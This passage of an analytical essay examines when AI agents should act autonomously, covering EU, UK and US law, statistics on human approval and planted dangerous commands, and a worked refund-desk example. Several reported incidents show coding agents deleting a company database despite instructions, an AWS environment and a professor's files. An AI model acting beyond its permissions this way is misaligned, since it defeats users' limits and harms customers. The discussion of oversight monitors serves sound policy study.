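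A deployer might try to avoid Article 22 by adding a clerk who approves everything, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The 2018 guidelines reject such token involvement and require someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency calculated a woman's credit score, and a bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, since otherwise neither company might be fully answerable under Article 22.

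*SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies, but the reasoning could extend to an agent and a clerk in the same office. If the clerk draws strongly on what the agent proposes, the deduction may still fall under Article 22 despite the clerk's approval. The employer would need evidence that the clerk sometimes disagrees with the agent, and for good reasons.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting controllers rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The explanatory text says that controllers should still choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. An employer would thus have to compare one unsupervised agent with another, but not with an agent that needs a clerk's approval. This would remove the most important alternative from the decision about how much autonomy to grant.

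Britain has already gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with rules that have applied since February 2026. A company may now make most significant decisions automatically without showing that this is necessary for a contract, provided it tells people, lets them respond and contest the decision, and offers human intervention. The strict rules remain for sensitive data. A British employer could therefore let its agent dock wages more easily using clock records than using sickness records.

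The British reform removes a condition that had to be met before automating a decision and gives people a chance to complain afterwards instead. That may be enough for a worker who notices a £60 deduction and has time to dispute it, but it does little for one who doesn't check the payslip. It also means nobody has to consider before deployment whether the agent should make such deductions alone.

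### The American memorandum and its waivers

American federal agencies have followed memorandum M-25-21 since the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements.

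This is a real gate because failure has a consequence, but the agency operates it itself. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. Limited pilots can also be exempt.

The second ground for a waiver reverses the necessity test. An American agency may drop a safeguard by showing that it is an "unacceptable" impediment, whereas a European controller has to show that it can't achieve its aim with a less intrusive system. The result depends heavily on what counts as "unacceptable", which an official inside the agency decides. Counting the agencies that met the deadline is not enough to judge compliance in 2026, because an agency could report full compliance by improving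 its systems, waiving the hardest requirements or classifying fewer systems as high-impact.

### Britain's surveillance warrants

Surveillance warrants provide a much longer record of necessity and proportionality decisions. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can let an intelligence agency intercept someone's communications only after concluding that this is necessary for a listed purpose, such as national security, and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews both conclusions, and the warrant normally takes effect only if the Commissioner approves it. In urgent cases it can take effect before approval, but the Commissioner must decide within three working days.

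Both the minister and the Commissioner must consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result. The Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions by the standards courts apply to government decisions, which can leave the minister some room for judgement, as the words "reasonably believes" did for Bunnings. If the Commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the oversight body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide instead.

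*Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025), an announcement by the oversight body IPCO, says that Judicial Commissioners refused few applications in 2023, as in previous years, and that public authorities obtained just under 360,000 authorisations. Dividing the refusals by that total would not give a correct refusal rate, because the total covers all powers. Most authorisations are for communications data, such as who called whom, and those usually don't go to a Judicial Commissioner.

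In the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024*, the Commissioner, Brian Leveson, describes a "generally strong culture of compliance" among the authorities. If he is right, Commissioners have few bad applications to refuse. Commissioners also regularly ask for more information before they decide, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. An official who responds by improving a weak application will get it approved, and the refusal figures won't show that the first version was inadequate.

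### What a low refusal rate can mean

A low refusal rate is compatible with almost any quality of review. Let q be the share of applications that deserve refusal, s the probability that the reviewer refuses such an application, and f the probability that the reviewer wrongly refuses a good one. The refusal rate is

r = q × s + (1 − q) × f.

The refusal rate alone doesn't show how many bad applications reviewers approve. Suppose they refuse 1% of all applications and never refuse a good one. If only 1% of applications are bad, reviewers have caught them all. If half are bad, reviewers have caught only 2% of those, and 49 of every 99 approved applications should have failed.

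American figures show how much a refusal rate can leave out. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers government requests for surveillance in national security cases. For many of its orders, an official must certify that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain the information. The federal courts' report for 2016 counted 1,752 applications:

| Result | Number | Share |
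|---|---|---|
| Granted | 1,378 | 78.7% |
| Modified | 339 | 19.3% |
| Denied in part | 26 | 1.5% |
| Denied in full | 9 | 0.5% |

The court changed or denied about one application in five, though it denied very few in full. This is good evidence against the simplest accusation of rubber-stamping, but the figures don't show how important the changes were.

They also don't show whether the court caught the worst applications. In 2019 the US Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications. Its judges relied on the government for the facts and heard from nobody on the other side. Even a careful reviewer can approve a bad application if the applicant leaves out the damaging evidence.

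Better data would help to estimate q and s separately:

- **A second review.** Another reviewer examines a random sample of approved applications, with access to the underlying evidence. Many disagreements would suggest that the first reviewer misses bad applications.
- **Planted applications.** The oversight body submits some applications with known defects and counts how many the reviewers catch. This measures s directly.
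- **Changes and withdrawals.** Each application keeps its first version, so that anyone can see what the reviewer narrowed and what the applicant withdrew after questions.
- **Differences between reviewers.** If reviewers receive similar applications at random but refuse at very different rates, the result depends partly on who happens to read the file.

The deterrent effect is harder to measure, because a plan that officials drop for fear of refusal leaves no record. A sudden fall in applications when a gate takes effect would be some evidence of deterrence, but demand can change for other reasons. In Britain, applications have been rising by 9–10% a year.

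An oversight body could test reviewers by planting fake applications. This would be easier at a gate for AI agents than in a surveillance court, where inventing a suspect would raise obvious problems. For example, the body could apply to run a payroll agent unsupervised and include test results showing that the agent does equally well with an approval step. A reviewer who approved the application would have missed that running the agent unsupervised was unnecessary.

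### Who decides, and on what evidence

| Gate | Who decides | Main evidence | Can the answer be no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | The department, with higher approval for Levels III and IV | Its own answers, with expert review above Level I | Yes to full automation, rarely to the system itself |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A judge or independent authority | A reasoned request with objective evidence | Yes, and police must delete the results of urgent use |
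| AI Act, Article 27 | The deployer | Its own assessment | Only if the deployer chooses |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The controller, subject to later challenge | Its own case for necessity | Yes, but usually after deployment |
| M-25-21 | The agency | Its own tests and impact assessment | Yes, unless it grants itself a waiver |
| British warrants | A minister and a Judicial Commissioner | A written application | Yes, normally before surveillance starts |

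Under Article 5 and the British warrants, someone outside the applicant's organisation must normally approve the measure before it begins, and must consider whether it is necessary. Canada's Level IV systems also need outside approval, from the Treasury Board, but the directive sets no necessity test for that decision. Under the other rules, the organisation that wants the system makes the first decision, and all of these rules except Article 22 focus mainly on risk.

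Article 5 and the British warrants apply to fairly narrow requests, such as surveillance of particular people for a limited period. But an agent may make thousands of decisions about people nobody has named in advance. A reviewer can't approve each deduction, but could approve a kind of action for a fixed period, for example corrections of missing clock entries up to £50 for six months. The employer would then have to reapply with the results.

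Having a judge review every payroll agent would be too expensive. Canada's approach of requiring more senior approval for higher-impact systems would cost less, and Britain similarly reserves Judicial Commissioners mostly for the more intrusive powers. An internal reviewer from outside the payroll office might be enough for an agent that answers questions about holidays, while one that can dock wages on its own might need an external reviewer.

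Reviewers of an application to deploy an agent could also hear from the people it would affect. Surveillance courts can seldom do this, because warning the target would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. An employer has no such reason to hide its payroll agent, so night-shift workers could read the application and respond before the decision.

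## Does an agent with less autonomy do the job as well?

Night-shift workers who read the employer's application might ask why a clerk can't keep approving wage changes. To answer them, the reviewer needs to know how much the approval step slows payroll and how many wrong deductions the clerk stops. No published trial seems to have run one workplace agent with several degrees of autonomy and measured both its results and the harm it does. The evidence is scattered, and much of it concerns agents that write software, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

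| Alternative | In the payroll office | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | The agent prepares corrections, and a clerk checks and enters them | Laboratory studies of people checking an agent's work |
| Approval of every action | A clerk approves each wage change | An experiment with 1,053 testers, and usage data |
| Approval of risky actions | A clerk approves deductions above £50 | Usage data and small studies |
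| Narrower permissions | The agent can't open emails or delete records | Incidents |
| Reversible actions | Each change waits two days, and a clerk can cancel it | Incidents |
| No agent | Clerks correct wages by hand | Crash statistics for driverless cars |

### An agent that only drafts

When an agent only drafts, the result depends on how well a person checks the draft. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and the combinations did relatively better when the task was to create something. Adding a person tended to help where people were already better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better.

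By that finding, a clerk improves the payroll agent's drafts only if the clerk is good at spotting the agent's mistakes. Checking an agent is also harder than judging a single recommendation, because an agent's result comes from many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When they saw the usual long list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

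People may not notice when they stop checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how 12 people used AI in everyday life, found that they could describe paying less attention but might not recognise it as it happened. An employer therefore can't rely only on asking its clerks whether they check drafts carefully.

The order of work matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to anchoring, people's tendency to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own. A clerk who works out the correct wage before looking at the agent's draft checks it better, but then the agent saves hardly any time.

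### Approval of every action

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented to them. People seem to scrutinise a whole plan more than a single command, which is a reason to show a clerk the complete draft payroll instead of 1,000 separate changes.

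To find out how many bad requests people catch, Anthropic had an outside vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

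The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Programmers might be more careful with their own code, but even if they rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was dropping the requests as a default.

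Many users skip the approval step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

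Experienced users seem to replace approving an agent's actions with watching it and interrupting when needed. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This kind of supervision may work for a programmer at the screen, but it would be less effective for a payroll in which the agent changes hundreds of wages overnight.

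It is hard to say how much approvals reduce output. Business customers who adopted Claude Code's new default submit about 25% more code changes for review, but the keenest users may have been the first to adopt it. Within Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures show that fewer interventions and better results can occur together, but not that one led to the other, because the agent itself improved over those months.

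### A clerk who approves nearly everything

An approval step looks less intrusive than it is if the reviewer assumes that the clerk reads everything. Suppose the payroll agent proposes 1,000 wage changes a month and 10 of them are wrong. If the agent proposes w wrong changes and the clerk stops a share s of them,

w × (1 − s)

still reach someone's pay. A clerk who stops 90% lets one wrong change through. One who stops 13.6%, like the testers, lets through about nine, which is hardly better than having no clerk at all. Payroll clerks may do much better than the testers, but nobody can tell without measuring s.

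The same assumption can make the approval step look faster than it is. In the earlier example, approvals take eight hours a month, which leaves the clerk less than 30 seconds for each of the 1,000 changes. If a proper check takes two minutes, approvals take 33 hours, and the agent saves 23 of the original 60 hours instead of 48. The employer has to choose one version of the approval step and use its actual time and catch rate in the comparison, rather than combine the speed of quick approvals with the safety of careful ones.

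*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes a similar point about how organisations describe their agents. If people approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. The paper lists evidence that an organisation could give for a claim of human approval:

- how long reviewers take, and how often they edit or reject a proposal
- whether the screen shows them what the action would affect and its consequences
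- how good their reviews are in a sample
- whether they notice planted errors, which the system blocks before they do any damage

A low catch rate may only mean that the employer designed the approval step badly, so it doesn't automatically entitle the employer to remove the clerk. Shortening the queue would help, but probably not enough, because the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six even when fresh.

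### Approval of risky actions only

A reviewer who tires can prevent more harm by seeing fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of them. Suppose a clerk who reviews all 1,000 wage changes stops one of the 10 wrong ones. If the clerk reviews only the 100 riskiest, and these include seven of the wrong ones, the clerk does better by stopping just two. Reviewing only the riskiest changes also takes less time, so it can be both safer and faster than requiring approval for every action.

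The employer has to decide which actions are risky, and people disagree about that. In the same paper, reviewers who labelled 125 actions by a coding agent agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A payroll office can decide more easily than a software company because it can sort wage changes by amount.

One simple rule is to require a person's approval for every irreversible action. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents were irreversible, such as emailing a customer, so a person would review about eight requests per 1,000 actions. But Anthropic used its own AI model to classify the actions, each in isolation. The rule would also miss much of what matters to the night shift. An employer can repay a wrong deduction, but the worker may already have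 missed a rent payment.

Some products already combine several limits on autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

In auto mode, Claude Code's new default, a classifier, instead of a person, judges the risk of each action. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's own. The agent then usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. When given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%. The testers had refused six of the 116 it missed, so adding human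 approval to the automatic check would have raised the share stopped in this experiment to 89.6%.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and people who approve manually may work on different projects. In a separate test by Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of artificial attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

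These results complicate the necessity step. Auto mode gives the agent more autonomy by letting it act more often without a person's approval, yet auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. An employer that compares an unsupervised payroll agent only with one supervised by a clerk may therefore overlook the best alternative, which could be a system that automatically blocks any deduction that doesn't match a gap in the clock records and sends only the blocked ones to the clerk.

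An agent can also decide for itself when to ask for help. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how often an agent in a Minecraft-like crafting game could fail before it had to ask a person. A higher limit saved human time but made failure more likely, especially when the agent had to make a stone pickaxe, the harder of two tasks. Without any help, the agent's success rate was close to zero. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent also won't ask for help when it is confident in a wrong answer, for example about a night-shift allowance.

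### Withholding an uncertain answer or adding a warning

If an agent passes only its uncertain cases to a human reviewer, the people in those cases get a different kind of decision from everyone else. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this is lawful under Britain's Equality Act 2010. It compares two designs for a system that helps a lender predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Under selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the lender decides unaided. Under selective friction, the lender sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

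Both designs need a measure of uncertainty. If p is the probability that the model assigns to repayment, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when p is 0% or 100%, and 1 when p is 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the system would withhold or flag every prediction with p between about 32% and 68%.

Applying the same threshold to everyone may affect some groups more than others. Lenders often have less data on groups they used to exclude, so models tend to be less certain about members of those groups. Under abstention, these applicants would more often face a slower decision that depends on which loan officer they get. This could be indirect discrimination, which is unlawful unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The lender would have to consider less discriminatory alternatives, such as recalibrating the model, setting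 different thresholds for different groups, or using friction.

Sargeant and colleagues conclude that friction is legally preferable to abstention because it keeps everyone in the same process and doesn't discard information. They object to abstention largely because withholding a prediction helps only if people decide better without it, and the research they cite suggests that most human overrides of a model are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. But this research also counts against friction, since a lender might see the yellow flag on a favourable prediction and refuse the loan out of prejudice. Sargeant and colleagues report no experiment on this and accept that nobody knows whether friction leads to better decisions in practice.

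Payroll could raise the same problem. Suppose the agent is least certain about irregular shifts, and mostly women work them. If it leaves those cases to a clerk, women may wait longer to be paid. The employer would then need evidence that clerks working unaided make fewer mistakes with irregular shifts, and should consider letting the clerk see the agent's answer with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues also suggest recording why the person agreed or disagreed with the system, which they think is probably the best protection against automatic approval.

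### Narrower permissions and reversible actions

Limits on permissions should be more reliable than approvals because they don't depend on anyone's attention. The evidence comes mainly from incidents, which can't show how often narrower permissions prevent harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collected 695 public incidents at low and high levels of autonomy, and says the numbers reflect what people reported, not how common each failure is. An individual incident can still show which limit would have stopped it.

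In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent had been doing a routine task and deleted the data on its own initiative to fix a problem with credentials. It did so despite instructions not to run destructive commands without the user's approval. Rental firms lost access to customer records and bookings in an outage of more than 30 hours.

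Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, the company that hosted the database, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent made the deletion with an access token it found on the user's computer, which worked for everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment, but the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. A token limited to what the task required could have kept the agent away from the live database. Railway's website already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data at once. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same 48-hour delay to that interface. The delay wouldn't have stopped the agent, but with it PocketOS could have reversed the deletion almost immediately.

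Amazon and its critics disagree about whether autonomy or permissions caused an outage at its cloud business in December 2025. Engineers had asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", saying that Kiro normally asks for authorisation and that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. But a senior employee quoted by The Decoder said engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem "without intervention" in at least two outages. Amazon denies that a second event affected its cloud services.

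Both explanations of the December outage can be correct. Credentials that didn't allow Kiro to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion even with no one watching. An approval step might have prevented it too, if the approver had understood the request. Amazon's remedies include mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, so it evidently didn't think correcting one employee's permissions was enough.

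Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a smaller accident. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox. Renumbering pages doesn't require permission to delete anything else, and the agent could have worked on a copy. Either limit would have prevented the loss with almost no effect on the task.

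Reversibility reduces the severity of a harm more than its probability. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers still went more than 30 hours without their bookings. For wages, how much it helps to be able to undo a deduction depends on timing. If the agent finishes two days before payday and tells workers about each deduction, they can object before they lose any money, but after payday the employer can only repay them.

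Narrower permissions could also make an agent worse at its job, as some people told the ICO. There is little data on this. One small benchmark suggests that tighter direction, at least, can help. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave an agent the same 12 financial tasks with brief, vague instructions and with instructions that specified the files and formats to use:

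| | Vague instructions | Specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |
| Average number of steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost | $0.137 | $0.124 |

The specific instructions count as "low autonomy" in the benchmark, although they changed neither the agent's permissions nor its need for approval. They also gave the agent information it otherwise had to work out itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about permissions, but it is evidence against the assumption that an agent always does better with more freedom.

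### No agent

Doing without an agent can cause more harm than letting one act alone. The best evidence comes from driving. Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were also involved in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

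These are Waymo's own calculations. It adjusted the human figures for the streets its cars use most and for injury crashes not reported to the police, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, reached a similar result with older data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examines about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes serious enough to report to the police was smaller, at 68%, and varied from city to city.

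At the necessity step, a human driver is therefore not a less intrusive alternative to a Waymo car, at least as far as injuries are concerned. A passenger or pedestrian would bear a greater risk with a human driver, so the alternative fails the condition B(a) < B(m), however well it transports people.

The figures compare driverless cars with ordinary drivers, so they don't show whether a Waymo car would be safer still with a person ready to take over. The institute warns that partly automated cars, which need constant supervision, bring their own risks because monotony tires drivers and many trust the system too much. Nobody could approve each turn of the wheel in time, but a payroll clerk has days to check a deduction, so the employer can't assume Waymo's result applies to payroll.

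A necessity test can borrow the method Waymo used when it counted the same kind of harm, over the same distance and in similar places, for driverless cars and the human drivers they replaced. Few employers know how often their payroll clerks get wages wrong, which they would need for a similar comparison. If the clerks make mistakes in 2% of corrections and the unsupervised agent in 1%, returning to manual payroll would double the number of wrong wages, although it might still expose fewer private emails.

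## How would the test be written for an agent, and what would it decide in a worked case?

An employer that has measured its clerks, its agent and the designs in between still needs a rule for choosing among them. The four steps of the test supply most of that rule, but they don't specify how well an option must perform, and an organisation can exploit that omission. Serco had already installed its scanners when it told the regulator that only the complete elimination of false clocking would be enough. A written test for agents should therefore define success before anyone picks a design.

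### A procedure in nine steps

The applicant is the organisation that wants to deploy the agent, and the reviewer is whoever can refuse permission.

1. **State the aim.** The applicant names the result it wants, without mentioning an agent.
2. **Fix a minimum level.** Before choosing a design, the applicant writes down how well any option must achieve the aim, why that is enough, and how it will measure the result.
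3. **List the alternatives.** These include using no agent, using a fixed program, and using the same agent with less autonomy or fewer permissions. The reviewer can add others.
4. **Measure each option.** The applicant records how well each one achieves the aim and how much harm it does, using similar cases and the same definitions.
5. **Discard what falls short.** Options below the minimum level drop out.
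6. **Take the least harmful option that remains.**
7. **Balance.** The reviewer asks whether this option gains enough over any less harmful one, including those discarded in step 5, to justify the extra harm. An applicant that wants a more harmful option has to justify it in the same way.
8. **Set limits.** The approval lists what the agent may do alone, what needs a person's agreement and what it may never do.
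9. **Set an end.** The approval expires on a fixed date, and certain changes trigger a new assessment before then.

The order of the steps is meant to stop organisations from passing without meeting the test. For example, an applicant can't permanently exclude a milder design by setting the minimum level just above it, because the design is considered again in step 7.

### Why the minimum level comes first

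*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a similar test for teams deciding whether to build an agent at all. The team would complete an "Agency Justification Record" before choosing the system's architecture. The record has six criteria, such as whether the task is too open-ended for a fixed procedure and whether the team can contain any harm. For the last criterion, the team must name a measurable improvement that would justify the added complexity. In one example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges has to cut delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

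Naming the figure in advance is meant to prevent "post-hoc rationalisation". The record can also lead to a refusal, as when a proposed code-review agent fails four of the six criteria and the team uses a simpler system instead. But Arora and colleagues compare the agent mainly with the existing process and simpler software, so a team whose agent beats that baseline doesn't have to check whether a less autonomous version would have beaten it too.

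Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, build a minimum level into the proportionality test itself. They ask how much testing the EU may demand from companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Each possible evaluation has an effectiveness, meaning how much it reveals about a risk, and a burden on the company. The three steps then become:

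- **Suitability:** the evaluation reaches a minimum level of effectiveness.
- **Necessity:** no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The evaluations that pass form a Pareto frontier, a curve along which more effectiveness always costs more burden.
- **Balancing:** the regulator picks a point on that curve.

This makes suitability more demanding than it is in Canadian courts. However, Mougan and colleagues count burdens on AI companies, such as computing costs and access to sensitive parts of a model, not the burdens an agent places on other people. To use their method for an agent, a reviewer has to replace the company's burden with the harm to those people. Mougan and colleagues also leave the level of the minimum to further research.

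ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit rules for AI, has a written test for organisations that deploy AI systems. *Proportionality Study* (Chung and Crafer, 2025), a draft guide to the test, follows the German four-step sequence and explains what to record at each step. It sets no minimum level. A less restrictive alternative displaces the chosen system only if it is "equally effective", and an organisation may keep a system that is not the least restrictive if it can justify doing so. In the guide's example, a city that wants facial recognition in 15 parks might reject extra police patrols as too expensive or insufficient, and the guide does not require the city to try the patrols first.

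### The refund desk

In this invented example, an online retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month and aims to settle them quickly and correctly. It has set itself a minimum of settling 90% within a day, because it advertises that nine in ten customers get an answer in that time.

A request counts as settled once the retailer has paid or refused it. A lasting error is a wrongful refusal, or a wrongful closure of a customer's account, that still stands three months later. The retailer has four options:

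| Design | Who decides | Settled within a day | Lasting errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Staff decide every request | 70% | 60 |
| Drafts | The agent drafts each decision, and staff approve it | 86% | 50 |
| Split | The agent pays small refunds, and staff decide the rest, including all refusals and closures | 95% | 30 |
| Full autonomy | The agent decides everything | 99% | 140 |

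Under the split design, the agent pays 8,000 requests immediately and passes 2,000 to staff, who settle 1,500 of them within a day. Staff make fewer mistakes than they would without the agent because they have fewer cases to examine. Suppose also that all four designs keep payments on false claims below the retailer's limit, so they differ mainly in speed and lasting errors.

Companies recommend designs like the split design. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", and advises pausing the agent only for high-risk decisions. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* shows developers how to make an agent wait for approval before it cancels a customer's order.

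According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI also advises handing high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person. That mainly protects the retailer from overpaying. Customers need protection from wrongful refusals, so the split design sends every refusal to staff, however small the sum.

### Three versions of the test, two answers

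The 90% level rules out the staff-only and drafts designs. The test then selects split over full autonomy because split causes 30 lasting errors and full autonomy causes 140. Any other level up to 95% would give the same result because split also does less harm than the two slower designs, so the retailer doesn't need to justify choosing 90% over 85%.

A test of strict equal effectiveness gives the opposite answer. Split settles 95% of requests within a day and full autonomy settles 99%, so Split doesn't count as an alternative and full autonomy passes the necessity step. This is also the natural result under Chung and Crafer's wording. ForHumanity refuses to certify systems that have no human oversight, but a manager who monitors the agent and can step in might satisfy that rule. Mougan and colleagues would treat two options as equally effective if the difference were negligible, but here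 it is four percentage points, or 400 customers a month.

Full autonomy also passes the necessity step if the retailer raises the minimum level to 98%. If the retailer does this after seeing the results, the reviewer can point to the 90% that the retailer wrote down earlier. If the retailer chose 98% at the start, it is harder to object, and the reviewer has to ask what the figure is based on. A legal deadline or evidence that longer waits cause customers hardship would be a good reason. A wish to be faster than competitors would be a weaker one, especially for a retailer whose staff have been settling 70% within a day.

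The reviewer should also check what counts as settled, because a fast wrongful refusal improves the speed figure. If all 140 of full autonomy's lasting errors came from requests settled within a day, the agent settled only 97.6% of requests both quickly and without a lasting error, so it would miss a 98% level that required both. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for planning agent deployments, avoids this problem in its fictional bank, where a payment request doesn't count as complete if the payment is still pending or the customer has to call again to correct a mistake.

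The table also leaves out burdens other than lasting errors. If an outside supplier runs the agent and can read customers' purchase histories, the staff-only option intrudes less on privacy. A reviewer who thought this important would have to weigh the loss of privacy against the wrongful refusals, and the figures provide no way to make that comparison.

### 400 faster refunds against 110 lasting errors

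Suppose the retailer still wants full autonomy. Compared with the split option, full autonomy settles 400 more requests within a day but causes 110 more lasting errors, or about one for every 3.6 faster settlements. Balancing requires a judgement about whether the faster settlements justify the additional errors.

Pricing both the errors and the faster settlements makes the judgement easier. If a lasting error costs a customer £60, the 110 errors cost £6,600. Each faster settlement would have to be worth £16.50 to offset that, and few people would pay £16.50 to get a £60 refund a day or two sooner. The estimate of £60 per error is also probably too low for customers who lose their accounts.

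The retailer will want to count staff time as well. If each of the 2,000 cases takes staff six minutes, full autonomy saves 200 hours a month, or £4,000 at £20 an hour, which is only 40p per refund request. The saving is about £36 for each lasting error that staff would prevent, less than the £60 the customer would lose. So full autonomy fails even if the reviewer counts these savings in full, unless a faster refund is worth more than £6.50 to each customer. The reviewer should not count as savings any money the retailer keeps by wrongly refusing refunds.

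The result depends heavily on whether anyone thought of the split design, because an applicant who left it out would make full autonomy look ten times better. Compared with staff only, full autonomy settles 2,900 more requests within a day and causes 80 more lasting errors, or one for every 36 faster settlements. Even without counting staff costs, a faster settlement needs to be worth only £1.66 to justify the extra errors, and many reviewers would approve full autonomy on that basis.

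Chung and Crafer warn against deciding such cases by formula. They argue that a score can create false certainty, hide the context and lead people to stop thinking once a system has reached the target. ForHumanity therefore treats figures as evidence for a committee to consider. In the refund case, the £60 average would not show if most of the wrongful closures hit disabled customers who depend on home delivery. But a committee that had only descriptions of the designs might never notice the tenfold difference. The committee should see the figures and explain in writing any conclusion that they don't support.

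### Which benefits count

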